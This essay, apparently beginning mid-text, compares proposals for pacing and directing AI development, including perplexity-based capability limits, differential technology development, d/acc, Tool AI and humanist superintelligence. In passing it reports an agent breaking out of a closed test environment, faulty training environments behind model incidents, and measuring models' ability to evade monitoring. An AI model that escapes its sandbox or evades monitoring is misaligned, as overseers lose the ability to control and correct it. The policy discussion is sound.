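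Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are so close. He and Lifland could both be right. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay could halve its lead while barely changing when the world has to deal with dangerous AI. That is a poor trade if the only purpose is to gain time for everyone. But Anthropic also wanted to improve the security and alignment of its next model, and the forecast of a few days doesn't include that benefit. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

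Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably need an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree about how hard alignment is, which determines how long a delay is worthwhile, and about how China would respond.

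### A limit measured in perplexity

In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies aren't left behind. It says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of a closed test environment.

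The essay suggests perplexity as a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, but it doesn't give the first limit or say who would enforce it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use a closely related number called loss. Developers measure both after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.

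Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes Pachocki's data and publishes Anthropic's own, but finds three problems with using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarizes these problems.

The first is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on capability, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining.

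The second problem with a perplexity limit is that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would presumably score badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and easier to enforce than a vague demand that companies show their models are safe.

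Kaplan's third objection to the limit is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a limit meant to make AI safer might push developers towards a more dangerous way of building it.

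Kaplan would combine loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Such measures would also let rivals see how close they are to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues found could make a race more dangerous. That risk seems worth taking if an agreement really binds the companies. If they publish their scores but never agree on a limit, the scores may only help them see who is catching up.

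### Speed and direction

Most of these proposals concern how fast AI improves, but some also address its direction. Amodei writes that developers need to "steer in the right direction" as well as slow down, and his waiting period of 60 to 90 days applies to a particular use of AI. During that time, a company could presumably use its new model to look for a cancer drug but not to build a better model. His other rules direct effort towards alignment, security and monitoring, which are choices about safeguards. Kaplan's third objection is also about direction, since it concerns which kind of training developers choose.

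But the proposals contain much less about what AI should be good for. Amodei begins his first essay with the diseases that AI might cure, and mentions that his father died of one that became curable a few years later. Yet his five elements don't favor medical research over advertising, and a company could follow all of them while working only on replacing clerks.

Altman and Brockman come closer to naming a direction when they say that AI should "maximize human empowerment". Their limit could also encourage empowerment, because it depends on how capable AI is relative to people and can loosen as human abilities grow. A developer that wanted to release a more powerful model would then have a reason to help people become more capable first. But perplexity doesn't measure what people can do. A new tool that helped nurses notice twice as many medication errors would narrow the gap between people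 and AI without changing the model's perplexity.

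## What would a goal that names a direction look like, and who would set it?

"Maximize human empowerment" is a direction, but a developer who adopted it would still have to decide what to build next. Critics of AGI have proposed several other goals, and their proposals should face the same questions as AGI:

- Does the goal rule anything out?
- Can anyone tell whether a developer is meeting it?
- Is it clear who is supposed to benefit?

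Suppose a charity aims to put a clean-water tap within ten minutes' walk of every household in a district by 2030. This goal rules out spending the money on a museum, and it is clear that the residents are meant to benefit. An inspector could check whether the charity had met it by timing the walks. If the goal were "progress", the charity could justify the museum too.

The three tests show only whether a goal gives direction, so a bad goal can pass all of them. A tobacco company that wants every adult in Ohio to smoke, for the benefit of its shareholders, has a clear goal.

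### One budget, three projects

Imagine a developer with $100 million for research next year, enough to do one of these projects well:

- Coding agents that write, test and release software for days at a time without supervision. Expected sales are $300 million.
- A biological defense system that looks for new viruses in sewage and helps laboratories design vaccines. Expected sales are $40 million, because few people pay for protection between pandemics.
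- A medical assistant that suggests diagnoses and tests to doctors and nurses. Expected sales are $150 million.

A developer who followed OpenAI's charter would probably choose the coding agents, because they are highly autonomous and do work that companies pay for. But the charter doesn't rule out the other two, since diagnosis and virology are also valuable work. People could count the jobs in which AI outperforms humans, though they would disagree about how many it would take to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but it doesn't specify who should get priority.

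Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, thinks employers are the real beneficiaries. In Keep The Future Human, he argues that AI can make workers more productive without being AGI, and that AGI adds the ability to replace them one for one. He says companies will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker but not for a tool that helps one. That is too strong, because banks pay more than that for their traders' data terminals. Still, replacing a programmer saves a whole salary, which helps explain why the coding agents have the highest expected sales.

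### Defense before danger

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed it in *Differential technology development* (2022). The 2022 paper distinguishes defensive technologies, such as a vaccine against a virus, from safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, and substitutes, which replace it. For a coal plant, carbon capture equipment is a safety technology and a wind farm is a substitute.

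Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, discusses Bostrom's conjecture in a chapter with a similar title, *Differential Technology Development*. The conjecture is that people will eventually gain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research more or less stops. If that is true, nobody can prevent dangerous inventions forever, but people can still influence the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

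Suppose someone will invent a dangerous technology in year 10 and a defense against it in year 15, and that each year without the defense carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. With these invented numbers, the total risk depends on the length of the gap:

| | Danger arrives | Defense arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Speed up the defense | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 4.0% |
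| Delay the danger | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 | 4.0% |
| AI speeds up both, but the danger more | Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 | 13.2% |

The last row is a reason to doubt that general AI will take care of defense by speeding up all research. A new virus is dangerous as soon as it exists, but air filters protect people only after someone installs them in schools and offices, and AI may not speed up installation much.

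A developer that adopted this goal would choose biological defense. It would also delay the coding agents if they were likely to help attackers before companies had secured their software. It would have no particular reason to build the medical assistant, however many patients that helped, unless the assistant also reduced some danger from another technology.

The goal rules out quite a lot, but it's hard to tell whether a developer is meeting it, because we can see that a vaccine arrived before a virus but not when each would have arrived otherwise. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing, and conclude that both are sometimes possible. Meeting the goal would benefit everyone exposed to the danger.

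### Defense without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a more political version of this idea, which he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that protection shouldn't depend on giving more power to a central authority, because the authority may be part of the problem. He thinks government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, for example, and he criticizes the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

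Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. People carry pocket air testers, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay home if infected, and that is enough to end the outbreak. The arithmetic is plausible. If filters had cut the number of people each patient infects from 3 to 2, and 60% of patients then infected nobody, the average would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would shrink.

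In AI, Buterin wants developers to build tools rather than highly autonomous agents, and he would like liability law to favor "mecha suits for the human mind" over self-sustaining new forms of intelligent life. His goal therefore rules out the coding agents as described. He also regrets that the leading vaccine projects are proprietary, partly because secrecy reduces public trust in them, so the developer should publish its designs for the biological defense project. It could check whether a particular defense works, for instance by testing whether its monitors detect a virus in time, but measuring whether defense is gaining on attack across a whole field is much harder. Buterin is clearer than most about who should benefit, since he wants technology that protects people whoever is in charge.

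The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't time to build all these defenses, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin's first answer is legal liability for the harm AI does. Liability could fall on users, on companies that offer or develop the AI, and perhaps on the owners of any equipment the AI hacks, which would give them a reason to secure that equipment.

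If that weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own military. The proposal is oddly centralized for someone who distrusts central authority, although a body that can only stop everyone at once is less open to abuse than one that can choose whom to stop. Buterin considers both measures temporary, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

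### Tools that people control

Aguirre's own proposal rules out more than any of the others. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, wide generality and high capability in one system. He would prohibit that combination and encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaGo, for example, is extremely capable but only plays Go. Systems with two of the three properties would need careful management. He doesn't claim that all tools are safe, and compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

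Under Aguirre's proposal, people would make the important decisions, and any system that acted on its own would need a guarantee. The guarantee would be a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. People can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much longer ones. This seems more realistic now that AI can produce and check proofs of major theorems. Even with such a proof, people might not notice when they need to switch the system off.

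Under Aguirre's proposal, the developer couldn't build the coding agents as planned, because they would be autonomous, capable and probably based on a general model. It could build a version that proposes changes for programmers to approve, or one that rewrites old software so that people can prove it is secure, which Aguirre wants governments to fund. He would allow both of the other projects, but his proposal doesn't rank them. He also disagrees with Buterin about publishing. People can usually remove a powerful model's safeguards once they can download it, so Aguirre wants strict limits on what developers release, which matters a great deal for software that helps design vaccines.

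Aguirre admits that avoiding AGI would delay some cures, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that it's still better to wait until people can build AGI safely, because "almost everyone" would then enjoy the benefits. That is true if the delay is short, except for people who are seriously ill now. In the essays he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he also calls for liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

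Some of the same ideas appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Several of its principles are easy to check, such as labeling AI content that people could mistake for human work, but others are not, such as the principle that AI should "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users. Signatories agree only with the spirit of the principles, so they could still disagree about whether a particular product is acceptable.

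### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft also says that it wants to keep people in control, but it is still pursuing superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes very advanced systems that address particular problems, tend to be specific to one domain, and have limited autonomy. He contrasts this with a "directionless technological goal" and expects these systems to be easier to control than one designed to outperform people at everything.

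A developer who took this literally would choose the medical assistant, because Suleyman calls medical superintelligence the kind "we need more than anything". Biological defense would also fit, but it isn't among his main examples. The limits on autonomy ought to rule out the coding agents, though he doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much. The domains are vague too. One of his examples is very broad, a companion that helps everyone learn, act, be productive and feel supported.

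Medicine at least offers a way to measure progress. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. He also promises AI that will "support and grow human roles, not take them away". Comparing the AI alone with doctors alone doesn't test that promise. Microsoft would also have to measure how well doctors do with the system's help and whether hospitals that buy it keep training new doctors.

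Reporters disagreed about how much the new goal meant. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the effort as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. Both could be right, since a company that is trying to catch up can also promise to put human control first. The promise would be easier to believe if Microsoft held back a profitable system because people couldn't control it well enough.

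### Benefiting people

The fallback goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest, the "support and benefit of human beings", isn't technical at all. By itself it hardly rules anything out. The coding agents would benefit companies that need software, the sewage monitors would benefit people in a pandemic, and the medical assistant would benefit patients. Everyone is supposed to benefit, as with OpenAI's mission. (The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that Goldfeder and colleagues propose has a similar problem, because it depends on an undefined notion of utility.)

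The goal does better on the second test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that there are well-established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of particular people. For example, a developer could run a trial in rural clinics and count how many patients get the right diagnosis. Their call for many specific goals is also more useful than their slogan. They want the people affected to help choose the goals, and they suggest spreading computing power more evenly across different goals instead of putting most of it into AGI. If nearly every other developer is building coding agents, that is a reason to choose one of the other projects.

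In *AGI*, Jonathan Rowson (2026), a writer on philosophy and society, finds a tragic irony in the search for alignment, because people are trying to give AI the right goals after choosing the wrong goal for AI. He thinks most of the world's major problems come from faults such as greed, delusion, warmongering and bad incentives, which greater intelligence would probably amplify. As he puts it, "the problem with Satan is not that he has a low IQ". He makes a possible exception for medicine, where open-ended reasoning might help with incurable diseases.

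Medicine is a large exception, because many people die of diseases that nobody can cure. There are others. Cheap solar power, for example, may not make people less greedy, but they will burn less coal. Rowson is more persuasive about war, where a general with better AI may simply fight more effectively.

His argument fails most of the tests for a goal. It rules out pursuing AGI, but he offers nothing to pursue instead, so there is nothing to measure and no particular group to benefit. He says he isn't sure what follows from it and asks his readers for ideas. A developer who agreed with him might choose the medical assistant, but only because of his exception.

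| Goal | Does it rule anything out? | Can anyone tell if it's being met? | Is it clear who benefits? | Choice of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, as in OpenAI's charter | Very little | Partly | Everyone, in no stated order | Probably coding agents |
| Differential technology development | Dangerous work that outpaces defenses | With difficulty | People exposed to the danger | Biological defense |
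| Defensive acceleration | Autonomous agents; reliance on central control | For single defenses | Everyone, whoever is in charge | Biological defense, with published designs |
| Controllable tools | Systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable | Yes, if the guarantees are possible | People in general | Either of the other two, but not the coding agents |
| Humanist superintelligence | Unlimited autonomy, without a stated limit | In medicine, partly | Humanity | Medical assistant |
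| Supporting and benefiting people | Almost nothing | Yes, once someone names the people | Everyone | None |
| "AGI is the wrong priority" | AGI | No | No | Perhaps the medical assistant |

### Whose values count?

The developer's choice depends on how much it cares about patients, programmers and people who might die in a pandemic. People would weigh these groups' interests differently, and a small group wrote each of these proposals.

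The philosopher Iason Gabriel considered a similar problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that people don't have to agree on the true theory of morality before they can align AI. They need principles that are fair to people who disagree, and that those people could accept on reflection. He explores three ways to look for them:

- **Find what people already agree on.** People with very different religions might agree that a medical assistant must never lie to a patient, just as people with different beliefs support many of the same human rights.
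- **Choose behind a veil of ignorance.** This is John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing who you will be. Someone who might turn out to live far from any doctor would probably want the assistant to reach remote clinics early.
- **Combine people's opinions**, for example by voting.

Majority voting can fail to pick a winner. Suppose the public splits into three equal groups. The first ranks coding agents first, then biological defense, then the medical assistant. The second ranks biological defense first, then the medical assistant, then coding agents. The third ranks the medical assistant first, then coding agents, then biological defense. Two thirds then prefer coding agents to biological defense, two thirds prefer biological defense to the medical assistant, and two thirds prefer the medical assistant to coding agents. Whichever project the developer chooses, a majority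 would prefer a particular alternative. The developer can use a different voting rule to pick a winner, but then whoever chooses the rule may decide the result.

Companies have asked the public a narrower question, how a chatbot should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 American adults to write rules for one. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's using Polis, an online system that Buterin also recommends for community decision-making. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting rules overlapped with those in Anthropic's own rules.

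Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories, such as disability and age.

The experiment included only Americans, although people all over the world use chatbots. It also began after Anthropic had decided to build a chatbot, so participants could influence how it talked to a sick person but not whether the company spent the money on detecting viruses instead. To ask the public about direction, a developer would have to consult people before it commits its budget, when there is no product for them to try. It would also have to explain three unfamiliar technologies to busy people, so it might get better answers from a few hundred people with a week to study the question than from a million with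 a minute each.

### Can anyone choose well?

Even a fair procedure could choose badly, because most capabilities have both good and bad uses. Aguirre considers cures for diseases, longer lives and fusion power largely "single-edge" technologies, likely to do much more good than harm. But the knowledge used to cure a disease may also help someone spread one. The best response is to judge particular products instead of whole fields. A sewage monitor is nearly useless as a weapon, but software that designs vaccines might also help someone design a virus that evades them. The developer could build the monitor first and give only vetted laboratories access to the design software.

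Another objection is that a word like "benefit" is as vague as "AGI". Even a fairly precise account of what would be good for workers has drawn this complaint. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish five kinds of technological change and conclude that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, still isn't sure that anyone knows what the term means.

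The medical assistant shows why "benefit" is hard to define. If it lets nurses make diagnoses that only doctors could make before, nurses' work becomes more valuable, but doctors' expertise may become less valuable. The developer can avoid some of the vagueness by choosing a specific aim, such as halving the time that patients in rural clinics wait for a correct diagnosis, but this requires deciding who should benefit. Defenders of AGI can make their goal more specific too, but even a perfect definition of AGI wouldn't have to specify who it should help.

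People who try to steer technology also have a poor record. Sandberg describes how the dairy industry helped get margarine banned in Canada for most of the years from 1886 to 1949, and how the United States failed to contain encryption software in the 1990s. Some attempts have succeeded, including a 1995 agreement that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. Training a frontier model needs enormous data centers, but many people want the result and no single authority is in charge.

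This is a better argument against bans than against funding protective technology. Buterin accepts that central planners often choose badly, and wants to spread the choice among many people. He also thinks planners ask questions that are too hard. In one well-known study, for example, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. He would instead ask jurors small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a particular vaccine. Competing AI models would estimate the answers to the remaining questions, and the models that best matched the jurors' answers would determine how to divide the money. That could work well for crediting past contributions, but someone would still need to tell the jurors that vaccines were the aim.

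Companies worry most that a developer that restrains itself may fall behind. The developer that builds sewage monitors gives up $260 million in sales, and a rival that builds the coding agents can spend the extra money on its next model. Suleyman admits that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster, and thinks that preventing this will take coordination among companies and governments. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* similarly argues that future generations might abandon Buterin's proposal if their incentives make it hard to follow. On a panel that MIT Sloan reported on, Daron Acemoglu called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI" and said that technology companies' business models don't fit well with helping workers either.

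A single developer can't do much about this, but its customers and governments can. If governments agreed to buy $300 million worth of sewage monitoring, the developer could choose biological defense without giving up any revenue. If courts made companies pay for the damage their coding agents did, the agents might no longer be the most profitable project. Elected officials would then set part of the direction through what they bought and what they made companies pay for, and voters unhappy with the choice could replace them.
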